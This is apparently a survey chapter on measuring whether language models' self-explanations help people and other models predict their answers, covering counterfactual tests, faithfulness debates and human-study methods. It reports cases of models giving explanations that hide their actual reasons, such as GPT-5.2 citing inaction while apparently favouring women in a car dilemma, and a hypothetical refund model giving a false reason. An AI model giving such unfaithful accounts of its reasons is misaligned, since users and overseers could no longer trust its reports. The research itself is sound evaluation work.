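The same explanations can help a lot or very little in predicting a model's answers, depending on the questions asked. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made seven sets of counterfactual questions by changing questions from StrategyQA. Language models wrote three of the sets. The other four followed linguistic rules: replacing a key term with a similar or broader one, replacing a word such as "all" with "some", adding a relevant fact, or changing a condition. For example, a question about whether Mount Fuji would rise above the surface of the Sea of Japan became one in which sea level was 4,000 meters higher. A newer model, GPT-4.1, predicted GPT-4's answers with and without GPT-4's explanations. Step-by-step explanations raised its accuracy by 23 percentage points on questions where a word such as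 "all" or "some" had changed, but by only 1 point on questions with an added fact, where it already predicted 82% of the answers correctly without an explanation.

Mayne and colleagues, whose normalized gain the previous section described, identify three ways that changed questions can spoil a test. The first is changing too little. Most earlier tests altered one feature at a time, which misses how features combine. For example, a model might consider a patient at risk only if the patient is old and has high blood pressure. If the test starts from a young patient with normal blood pressure and changes one of these features at a time, the model's answer never changes, so an explanation that leaves out both features passes.

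Editing a question to create a counterfactual can also make it incoherent. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method to a breast cancer dataset, it changed a patient's age from her sixties to her thirties but kept the statement that she had reached menopause at 40 or later. Another edit promoted an employee to an executive position with an entry-level salary. A model's answers about such cases are weak evidence of how it treats real patients and employees.

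The third fault in a counterfactual question is straying too far from the original. One of Chen and colleagues' sample questions was whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it. The answer was no, because the hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The changed question was whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. The explanation gives the pea's weight and the method of comparison, but the predictor also needs the weight the model would use for a dollar bill. The sample prediction is yes, since a bill weighs about 1 gram. If the model used 3 grams, it would answer no, and the test would count this against the explanation even though the model had compared weights the same way.

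Chen and colleagues recognized this difficulty. They discuss a model that wrongly believes pigs are not omnivores, and decided that people should still use their own knowledge, because finding out what the model believes for every question would take too long. That rule is sensible for measuring how well an explanation serves a user, who will be just as surprised whichever belief caused the wrong prediction, but it is poor for deciding whether the explanation was true. How much the questions differ also matters in practice. When Mayne and colleagues raised the maximum number of features that could differ from one to three and then to five, the normalized gain fell each time.

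### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

To avoid these faults, Mayne and colleagues built most of their questions from real records. Six of their seven datasets describe people, and the model must predict heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, whether an employee will quit, whether someone earns over $50,000, or whether a bank customer will open a deposit account. The researchers turned each record into a short description and paired it with another record that differed in at most two features. They also made sure that the records near each original included both outcomes. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one of two groups. Its paired questions involve the same kinds of characters in different numbers.

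Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. Eighteen models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families answered the questions and explained their answers. Five language models then predicted each model's answer to the second question, once with only the first question and answer and once with the explanation too.

Without explanations, the predictors were right 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the model they were predicting. With the model's explanations, they were right 70% to 82% of the time. The normalized gain, which is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed, ranged from 11% to 37% across the eighteen models.

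The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest gain. Within the Qwen 3 family, the gain rose with every increase in size, reaching 36%. The proprietary models showed no such trend. Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable of its family, had a gain of 28%, below Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 34%. The Qwen models' explanations for users were more useful than their private reasoning, which was about five times as long.

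The gain varied widely by subject. Across models, the gain was 43% on diabetes and 6% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse, with a normalized gain of −30%.

Explanations helped partly by correcting the predictors' tendency to assume that a changed question would get a changed answer. When the model had kept its answer, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Predictors that made this mistake less often had less to gain. Accuracy rose from 65% to 77% for Qwen3-32B and from 79% to 84% for the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, which is about 34% and 23% of the possible improvement. The measured benefit therefore depends on the predictor as well as the explanation.

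#### Explanations from other models

Any sensible account of heart disease might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The predictor's gains were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points smaller with the replacement explanations in all five families, even when a stronger model had written them.

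One case shows how a model's own explanation can help. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time there, and Sonnet 4.5 on her low pay and junior position given her age and degree. In the second question, she had a higher degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' second answers when they had each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

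Such cases are a small part of the total. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 36% with the models' own explanations and 32% with explanations borrowed from other models that gave the same answer. In every family, borrowed explanations produced close to nine-tenths of the original gain or more. Predictors could therefore have learned most of the same information from another model's explanation, such as which features usually matter for that kind of decision. The rest of the gain is specific to the model and is unlikely to be noise, since it appeared in every family.

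#### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition, with a rate of about 15% for Qwen 3 0.6B and 6% to 9% for the larger and proprietary models they list. The term is a little too strong, because the count includes questions that the predictors would have got wrong without any explanation, and some that the model answers inconsistently from one run to the next.

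In one of the car dilemmas, the car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. A reader of this explanation would have predicted the same choice with the genders swapped. But when the researchers swapped them, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. The two choices fit a preference for sparing women, which GPT-5.2 didn't mention in its explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

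The wider data give little support to the idea that misleading explanations generally come from models concealing a bias, though this case may look like an example. In the income dataset, misleading explanations were more common when the second question changed a person's education or occupation, but not when it changed their sex, race or age. Education and occupation matter most to the task and may be the hardest features to describe. The test also cannot properly score an explanation that describes the choice as random. In another dilemma with equal numbers on both sides, GPT-5.2 wrote that its choice was arbitrary. Checking that would require running the same question many times, and the main experiment ran it once.

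### When people make the predictions

The predictors in that study were all language models, but Hong and Roth also tested people. Their 28 volunteers, all university students, predicted GPT-4's answers to changed versions of 50 StrategyQA questions, first without its explanations and then with them. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a sentence or so about how they reached each prediction.

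Accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634 and confidence from 3.21 to 4.38. The accuracy gain is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. The normalized gain is about 5%, less than half the lowest in Mayne and colleagues' study. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict more accurately, but their data are much stronger evidence that explanations make people more confident. Everyone saw the explanations second, so practice may have contributed to both changes.

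The participants' comments suggest how people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Some found a rule in the explanation and applied it correctly. Others already expected the model to repeat its answer and took the explanation as confirmation. One participant noticed that an explanation depended on all conditions being met and that the new question changed one of them, but could not tell what the model would do. Another read that carrying mail is less dangerous than some other jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail leading someone away from a correct prediction.

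#### Why the gains differ

Hong and Roth's language-model predictors gained far more accuracy from the step-by-step explanations than their student participants did. GPT-4.1 gained about 15 percentage points and the weaker GPT-3.5 about 30. Much of this gap comes from the scoring. The language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the students had to choose yes or no. On the questions with a changed "all" or "some", where GPT-4.1 gained 23 points, it guessed on 39% of questions without the explanations and 66% with them. Its accuracy when it guessed barely changed, from 84% to 85%, so the explanations had mostly made it more willing to answer. Because the students had to answer, a similar effect in them could only appear as higher confidence.

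This does not explain the difference from Mayne and colleagues' results, because their predictors always made a prediction. A lack of room for improvement does not explain it either, since people began at 61%, slightly below the lowest starting point in the larger study. The subject matter is a more likely cause. Records about employees or patients list the same features every time, so an explanation that stresses short tenure is relevant to a second question in which the tenure has changed. An explanation about school lunches or Boeing 737s is mostly facts about one subject, and the changed question may depend on a condition that the explanation never mentions. Gains varied sevenfold across Mayne and colleagues' datasets, so a change of task alone could produce a gap this large.

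The explanations also came from different models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models may explain themselves better, although Mayne and colleagues found that more capable proprietary models weren't consistently better at it. Finally, people may get less out of the same text than a language model does. To separate these causes, researchers could give people some of the 7,000 pairs. Until then, the gains of 11% to 37% measure how much explanations help other language models, which may not be good stand-ins for people.

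### Written reasons compared with highlighted evidence

A later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared models' own explanations of their answers with feature attributions put into words. It used SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Three small open models, made by Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, answered one question about a passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted how each would answer another question about the same passage. To produce the attributions, the researchers altered parts of the passage, recorded how the answer changed, and inserted the most influential sentence or word into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

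| What the predictor saw | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| The most influential sentence and the key word in it | 8 to 9 |
| The model's explanation after answering | 3 to 4 |
| Influential text, reworded by another language model | about 2 |
| The most influential word | −1 to 1 |

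Rewording the evidence as fluent prose removed most of its value, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that convincing explanations are no better guides to a model's behavior than less convincing ones. The large advantage of step-by-step reasoning does not fit the earlier work. Both Chen and colleagues and the January study found little difference between reasoning written before an answer and an explanation written after it, and Mayne and colleagues found that the shorter explanations did better.

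The difference may come from what the reasoning contains. One model reasoned that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. After reading this, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer if asked when the Eastern office was founded. Without the reasoning, it had predicted a date. A careful reader could have learned the same thing from the passage without knowing anything about the model, so the reasoning helped with the task itself, as the calculus lessons in the previous section did.

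Hong and Roth tested how much one model's reasoning helps predict other models. Llama 3's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24 points for Llama 3 itself and by an average of 18 points for the other two models, so about three-quarters of the gain came from information about the passage or question that applied to any of the models. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations from other models kept an even larger share of the gain, even though the questions and models were very different.

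### Does predictive value show faithfulness?

Mayne and colleagues present their gain as a measure of faithfulness, where an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. They propose it partly because other measures are becoming less useful. Nobody can observe a model's true reasons directly, so researchers often planted a misleading hint in a question and checked whether the model reported following it. Newer models seldom follow such hints, which leaves few cases to check. Measuring prediction avoids this problem, because even a very capable model should change its answer when a relevant fact changes.

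An explanation can help users predict a model's answers without being faithful to the model's reasons. The refund model, for example, refused rude customers but cited their old purchases. Changing politeness and purchase date separately would expose the false explanation, but pairs taken from real data tend to keep linked features together. Realistic questions therefore make a test more relevant to ordinary use but less able to distinguish the true reason from a feature that accompanies it. An explanation can also be faithful but consist of numbers that nobody can use, so Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a stricter requirement than faithfulness.

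In the January study, Hong and Roth make only the more modest claim that explanations are useful. They state that explanations can improve predictions even if they are persuasive stories made up after the fact.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical. Their position paper, *From Plausible to Actionable*, calls self-explanations "questionably faithful" and argues that a language model has no access to the processes that produce its answers. The model writes an explanation the same way it writes anything else, so it is unlikely to be reporting observations of itself. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the decision being explained may not be the one the model would otherwise have made.

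The paper also objects to tests that change a model's input and compare its answers. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, or when only a comma changes, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean that its reasons changed. A model may also ignore its input and answer from what it learned in training, and invented questions may contain patterns that it can exploit. The paper sets simulatability aside in a footnote, on the grounds that it is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, and so does not address the argument for measuring gains directly.

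Several of these objections have less force against Mayne and colleagues' study than against older ones. It used mostly real records, and the researchers estimated how much of two models' error came from random answers. They also reworded the instructions to one model in three ways, and its gain stayed between 26% and 30%. The claim that models have no access to their own processes is harder to settle. Mayne and colleagues see the advantage of a model's own explanations as evidence of such access. But the same network produces both the answer and the explanation. If its training made it give weight to tenure, it may decide by tenure and also cite tenure in its explanation without observing itself. The advantage shows that a model's explanations match its behavior slightly better than another model's do, but not how the match comes about.

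Researchers can also test a model's account of itself without a predictor. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify a text and then edit it as little as possible so that their own classification would change. A model succeeded if it gave the edited text a different label. Larger models succeeded more often, and each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. When models first named the key evidence and then edited it, their edits were smaller and fell more often on words that people had marked as important. These edits looked more sensible to people but were less faithful to the model, because they changed its label less reliably. Larger models may have succeeded more often through the same task-solving shortcut that participants can use. A model that is good at recognizing a positive movie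 review can turn it into a negative one and then label it correctly, without knowing anything special about itself.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, but insist that no one can safely act on an unfaithful one. Rare failures therefore matter, and an average gain reveals little about them. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. The models they tested also had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and the researchers leave open whether the gains would hold for a model that was trying to hide its reasons.

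## What do think-aloud protocols and ratings capture that predictions miss?

A prediction score shows how often someone correctly predicts what a system will do, but not what they believe about it. For example, if a model refuses refunds for old purchases and people tend to return expensive items late, a customer who thinks the model refuses expensive items may predict its decisions as well as one who knows the real rule. A researcher can write test cases that separate the two beliefs, but only after thinking of both. Asking customers what they think the model does can reveal beliefs the researcher never considered.

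### Talking, teaching, drawing and sorting

In a think-aloud protocol, people say what they are thinking while they work on a task. In interviews and open written questions, they describe the system when prompted. In teach-back, they explain the system to the researcher as if teaching a student. In methods that rely less on speech, people may draw a diagram of the system's parts and connections, or sort cards naming its features into groups that seem to belong together.

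*Measures for explainable AI* includes a catalogue of these methods, with the strengths and weaknesses of each:

| Method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud during a task | Gives rich detail | Produces long transcripts that take a lot of work to analyze |
| Describing one's reasoning afterwards | Can be quick, and helps people learn | People can overestimate how well they understand |
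| Structured interview | Lets the researcher probe chosen beliefs | Depends on the interviewer's skill |
| Drawing a diagram | Can show causes and sequences | Takes time |
| Sorting cards | Shows which concepts people connect | Reveals little about events or processes |
| Choosing the closest of several explanations | Quick | People can overestimate how well they understand |
| Finding planted mistakes in an explanation | Helps people notice their own oversimplifications | People may explain the mistakes away |

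Some of these methods change the mental model they are meant to measure, because explaining something helps people learn it. If participants explain the system to the researcher before a prediction test, some of their accuracy may come from having explained it.

In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy reviewed 88 studies and found that researchers chose among these methods based more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. This was especially true in research on explainable AI and on self-driving and driver-assistance systems. The review offers nine guidelines to make the choice more deliberate.

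Results from different methods are hard to compare because each method assumes something different about what a mental model is, as Sanchez and colleagues point out in their workshop proposal. A card sort, for example, treats it as a set of related concepts, while a prediction test treats it as an ability. People can do well on one and badly on the other. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict it better. The paper therefore recommends using more than one method, and suggests that 10 to 12 representative participants may be enough for the slower ones. If their mental models match their performance, later studies can measure performance alone.

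### Can people report their own reasoning?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust what people say about their own thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot report why they did something. In one study, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by working out what a sensible reason would be, not by observing their own minds.

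Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of verbal reports depends on what the researcher asks and when. People can report what they are paying attention to at the time. Saying it aloud may slow them down but need not change how they think. Asking them to justify each step can change how they think, and asking long afterwards may lead them to fill in what they have forgotten. On this view, the shoppers could not report the effect of position because they had never paid attention to it.

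A think-aloud transcript is therefore good evidence of what a participant noticed and considered, but weaker evidence of what caused a prediction. The objection has less force when people describe the system instead of themselves. If a customer says that the refund model refuses refunds for old purchases, a researcher can check this against the model's decisions, regardless of how the customer came to believe it. It remains uncertain whether the customer uses this rule when predicting.

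Thinking aloud also takes up attention and can affect how people perform on a demanding task. For that reason, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked only six of the 40 people they supervised to think aloud while studying an AI that estimated borrowers' risk of default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan applications, with colors showing how much each detail about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate.

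The six transcripts show how people went wrong. Some participants made rules of thumb from a few striking cases. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed the effect of another detail, such as gender. Others assumed that having more dependents would always change the risk in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when it didn't. A prediction test would have counted these errors without showing their causes, which a designer needs to know to improve an explanation.

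### Turning words into a score

To compare groups of people, researchers have to turn descriptions into numbers. They can split each description into statements and count how many match an expert's. In an example from *Measures for explainable AI*, the expert's explanation of a car's cruise control contains six statements, such as that a control unit calculates the car's speed. A user who mentions three of them scores 50% for completeness. This score ignores false statements, so a user who also says that cruise control brakes for pedestrians would still get 50%.

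A rubric can award points for correct ideas and deduct them for errors. But people often write vaguely, so the scorer has to decide what an answer means. Two researchers, called coders, therefore score the same answers separately and compare results.

The share of answers on which they agree can be misleading, because two coders who labeled answers at random would sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

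kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between coders, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people describe the pattern that an AI used to classify curves. Two coders marked each description as correct, incorrect or giving no pattern, and agreed on 173, or 86.5%. After they settled their disagreements, 63% of the descriptions were marked incorrect, 18.5% correct and 18.5% as giving no pattern. Coders who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on 0.63² + 0.185² + 0.185², or about 47%, of the descriptions. Kappa is therefore (0.865 − 0.47)/(1 − 0.47), or about 0.75.

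The correction matters more when one label is rare. The same coders marked whether an answer described only the colors on the screen, not the curve. They agreed on 97% of the answers, but kappa was only 0.84. Only 23 of the 200 answers were of this kind, so random labeling at that rate would have produced about 80% agreement. A high kappa shows that two people can apply a rubric the same way, but the rubric may still be bad.

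### Describing an agent and predicting it

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, scored the same people on both descriptions and predictions. Their 124 participants were mostly students at Oregon State University, and none was a computer science major or had taken an AI course. They watched an AI agent control a tank in a simple game. On each turn, the agent had to attack one object on a map divided into four quadrants. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage.

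The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. For every possible attack, it estimated how many points it would gain or lose in future from each of six sources, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones. It chose the attack whose six estimates had the highest total.

One group of participants saw these estimates as "reward bars". Another saw saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the objects that most affected the agent's estimates. To make the maps, the researchers changed one property of an object, such as its health or which side it was on, and recorded how much the estimate moved. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither. Participants predicted 14 of the agent's decisions and gave a reason for each prediction. They saw the explanation for a decision only after predicting it.

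At the end, everyone described the steps in the agent's method. The rubric awarded 25 points for each of four ideas:

- The agent acts consistently.
- It tries to maximize its score.
- It attacks enemies, not friends.
- It prefers large targets (12.5 points) and healthy ones (12.5 points).

Participants earned 5 or 10 extra points for subtler correct ideas and lost up to 15 for a mistake, such as claiming that the agent tried to protect its own tank. Two researchers coded a fifth of the answers with 90.2% agreement, and one of them coded the rest. Changing the weights of the extra points and deductions made little difference to the comparison between groups.

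#### Better descriptions without better predictions

Participants who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The benefit was clear for reward bars (p = 0.012) but uncertain for saliency maps (p = 0.086). Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, described a flaw in the agent's estimates, which they could not have done by clicking on a target. The agent estimated heavy penalties for harming its friends even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes attacked at random and hit friends, and its estimates still reflected this after the random attacks had stopped.

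In the predictions, however, no group did best throughout. On three of the 14 decisions, the control group did best and the people who had seen both explanations did worst. Koujalgi and colleagues later rescored this study with partial credit and found no significant differences between the groups.

One of those three decisions suggests how a person can describe an agent's general behavior correctly but still mispredict its next action. A participant who had seen both explanations reasoned that the agent attacks healthier enemies, and chose the wrong target. A participant in the control group correctly chose the enemy that seemed to have the least health. The first participant's rule would have earned points in the rubric, because the designers wanted the agent to behave that way in general. A description tends to give the general rule, while a prediction test also covers exceptions. The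 rubric therefore measured agreement with the designers' account of the agent, which could differ from what the agent did on a particular turn.

The reasons participants gave for their predictions showed that reward bars changed how they thought, although the bars did not clearly improve their accuracy. People who had seen reward bars often predicted a move by imagining what the bars would look like for it. They did this more than three times each, on average, compared with once for people who had seen only saliency maps. Those who had seen only reward bars also mentioned the current state of the game less often than the control group did (9.1 times compared with 11.6). The bars also made the task more mentally demanding.

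Description scores may also depend on things other than understanding. In the control group, experience with strategy games correlated at 0.44 with description scores but only 0.09 with prediction scores. Experienced players may simply have had the words to describe what they saw. The groups with reward bars did not show this pattern, perhaps because the bars gave everyone those words.

### Three measures of the same 200 people

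Baer and colleagues compared predictions, descriptions and ratings in one experiment. Participants predicted whether an AI would put a curve into class A or class B. The researchers made each curve by adding a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to a line that wandered up and down at random. The random bumps were about as large as the added peak or valley, so participants needed help to find it. A heatmap showed them where to look but not whether to expect a peak or a valley, so it could stay on screen during the test without giving away the answer.

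The researchers set each answer themselves, based on the peak or valley they had added, instead of using a trained AI. They therefore knew the true reason for each answer and could control how faithful the heatmaps were. They shifted the heatmaps sideways so that they covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right region, and each participant saw only one of these four levels. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 scored predictions without it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

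| Heatmap correctness | Mean accuracy | Named the right rule | Named a wrong rule | Named no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data fit anything from a drop of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2. Accuracy differed little between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They suspect a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which a heatmap stops being useful.

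The averages don't show that participants were split. With fully correct heatmaps, some predicted the AI very well, but many did no better than chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 0.75. Less accurate heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

#### Good predictions with the wrong rule

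Of the 51 people who had fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases. Someone guessing would have only about a 0.6% chance of doing so well. But when asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of the 23 named peaks and valleys. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend or how much the curve varied, and two named no pattern.

In this group, 12 of the 14 people who named the right rule scored at least 0.8. Naming the rule was therefore good evidence that someone could predict the AI, even though predicting it well was poor evidence that they could name the rule. The link from naming to predicting was weaker at 85% correctness, where only eight of the 17 people who named the right rule scored that high. Some of the other nine may have written little more than "peaks", which the coders accepted as correct.

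The 11 participants who predicted well but did not name the rule may have learned to match shapes to classes without being able to explain how. Similarly, people in Berry and Broadbent's study of a simulated factory could control a process they could not properly explain. Alternatively, the 11 participants may have held a false belief about the AI and not relied on it when predicting. The difference matters if they have to explain the AI to a colleague, because those with a false belief would teach the wrong rule. A single written question can't separate these possibilities, so Baer and colleagues suggest think-aloud protocols or follow-up interviews.

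The written answers also helped explain some of the low scores. The people who described only the heatmap, for example by writing that the AI focused on the hot areas, may not have realized that they needed to look at the curve underneath. From the prediction scores alone, researchers could not have told whether these people had missed the curve or had understood the heatmap but failed to find the pattern.

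#### When ratings matched accuracy

Participants also rated the explanations. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That share fell only to 40% when the heatmaps were 70% correct, and to 37% when they were 55% correct, where almost everyone was close to guessing.

The ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly near zero when they were not. At 70% and 55% correctness, the weak correlations were partly unavoidable because accuracy varied so little. But accuracy still varied widely at 85%, and most of the ratings were unrelated to it. Even with fully correct heatmaps, ratings correlated with accuracy only among people who scored at least 0.8. These comparisons were exploratory and each group had about 50 people, so the exact correlations are uncertain. If the pattern holds, ratings are least informative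 about people with low accuracy, who most need help.

### Feeling able to predict a system

Users' ratings of an explanation might not match their prediction accuracy because the ratings measure something else, such as whether the explanation has enough detail. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a questionnaire that measures whether users feel able to predict a system. Users rate six statements from 1 to 7, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." The statements cover whether users have seen enough of the system's behavior, whether it behaves consistently, and whether they feel able to predict it overall. Answers on these three topics were so closely related that the researchers recommend averaging all six ratings.

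The researchers first tested the questionnaire on 200 people with an invented system that sorted colored shapes into two classes. Some versions of the system were inconsistent or came with few examples, and people's ratings reflected these differences. They then gave another 200 people a working program that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive. The program added up scores for individual words, so it made mistakes such as labeling "Wasn't good..." positive. Participants studied 20 of its answers, predicted its answers to new reviews and filled in the questionnaire. Some saw heatmaps of the important words, some saw bar charts of the same information, and others saw no explanation.

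People who saw heatmaps felt better able to predict the program than people who saw bar charts, but the format had no significant effect on how well they predicted it. The study can't show whether heatmaps raised that feeling or bar charts lowered it. The heatmap group also trusted the program less, so feeling able to predict a system is not the same as trusting it.

Two more groups saw versions of the program with random noise added to its word scores. They predicted it significantly less well than people who saw the version without noise, but did not feel significantly less able to predict it. Each of these groups had only 25 people, so the study could have missed a small drop in this feeling. Still, participants did not notice an inconsistency large enough to harm their predictions, although people in the shape study had noticed similar ones. Schuff and colleagues think this is because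 people can judge for themselves whether a restaurant review is positive, which may make the program seem familiar, whereas they have no opinion on whether a blue circle belongs in class A.

Across all 200 people, how predictable the program felt had a correlation of only 0.05 with how accurately people predicted it. But when Schuff and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for trust and other factors, they found that people who felt more able to predict the program were moderately better at it, while people who trusted it more were worse. These effects may largely cancel out, since people who feel able to predict a system also tend to trust it. A company that asked its users only how predictable its product felt would learn almost nothing about how well they could predict it.

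### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they understand things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, after finding that people rated their understanding of a device such as a crossbow lower once they had tried to explain it. People are less prone to the illusion with facts, because they can easily tell whether they know a country's capital but have more trouble telling what a complete explanation of a crossbow would include.

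Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI produce the same illusion. Besides the 40 people they supervised by video call, they had 107 people study the loan AI online without supervision. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A rating of 4 meant knowing how much each detail about a borrower mattered compared with the others, and 7 meant also knowing the effect of particular values and how they combined.

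| When participants rated their understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the AI's estimates | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing a description of how the AI worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised ratings online, but everyone saw them second, so some of the increase may come from having more time with the AI. Participants then got fewer than three of the eight prediction questions right on average, while guessing would get about two right.

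Writing a description significantly lowered ratings among the supervised participants, as in the original experiments. It had no clear effect online, where participants spent about seven minutes on it, compared with eleven under supervision. Explaining a system may reveal gaps only to people who make a serious effort. Answering the prediction questions did not significantly lower ratings in either group, so people did not notice how badly they were doing until they saw the results. The large drop after they saw the results is weaker evidence of an illusion than the drop after writing, since almost anyone would lower their rating after learning that most of their answers were wrong.

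A single rating of understanding therefore depends heavily on when researchers ask for it. The online participants would have seemed fairly confident if the study had ended with the prediction questions, but a few minutes later they rated their understanding a full point lower.

### Choosing a measure

A programmer might wrongly believe that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore. A prediction test would find this mistake only if it included such a file, and a researcher would include one only if they suspected the mistake. Thinking aloud would reveal it only if the programmer happened to think about those files during the session. An interview about how the agent decides which files to open would be more likely to reveal it. Open questions and interviews therefore suit the early stage of a study, when researchers don't yet know what people believe.

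Once researchers know about a belief, prediction questions are better for finding out how many people hold it and whether a warning corrects it. Each question has a definite answer, no coder has to interpret the response, and people don't need the right vocabulary to do well. Predictions are therefore the better main measure for comparing explanations or disclosures. Adding a few open answers can show why an explanation failed, as they did for the people who looked only at the heatmap.

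Ratings are the right way to measure how people feel, including how confident they are. Confidence matters as well as accuracy, because a programmer who is sure that a file is safe has no reason to check it. Researchers can find people who are confident but wrong by comparing confidence with accuracy on the same questions. They should collect ratings before showing participants their results. They should also wait until participants have made their predictions before asking them to describe the system, so that describing it doesn't change the predictions.

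## Can a language model stand in for the human predictor?

Prediction tests with people are slow and expensive. For *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) paid 335 people £9 each, about £3,000 in all, to predict AI systems' answers with one of two kinds of explanation or none. For *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 versions of a prediction test on a language model, GPT-4o mini, for about $7. Developers who want to compare dozens of explanation methods, or keep adjusting one, can't recruit new participants each time.

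A simulator is a program that makes the predictions in place of a person. Using one is worthwhile only if the explanations that help the simulator also help people.

### From trained students to prompted simulators

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues trained student models to imitate a teacher model. Some students learned only from the teacher's answers, while others also learned from explanations of those answers. No student saw explanations during the test. The researchers measured the value of the explanations by how much more often the students trained with them agreed with the teacher.

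*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) describes one way for a student to learn from explanations. The student is trained to match the teacher's explanations as well as its answers, for example by giving weight to the same words. The method assumes that good explanations will make the student better at imitating the teacher than bad ones or none.

People don't learn from a heatmap this way. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that Pruthi and colleagues did not try to copy the procedure of a human study, and that their student models' results differed significantly from those of their own human participants.

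Different simulators can also give conflicting results about how useful an explanation is. Hong and Roth used GPT-5 mini to predict how small models would answer questions about a passage, and also trained student models on the same explanations. For feature attributions written out in a fixed template, GPT-5 mini's gains had a weak or negative correlation with the student models' gains. At least one of the two simulators must therefore be a poor guide to how much these explanations help people.

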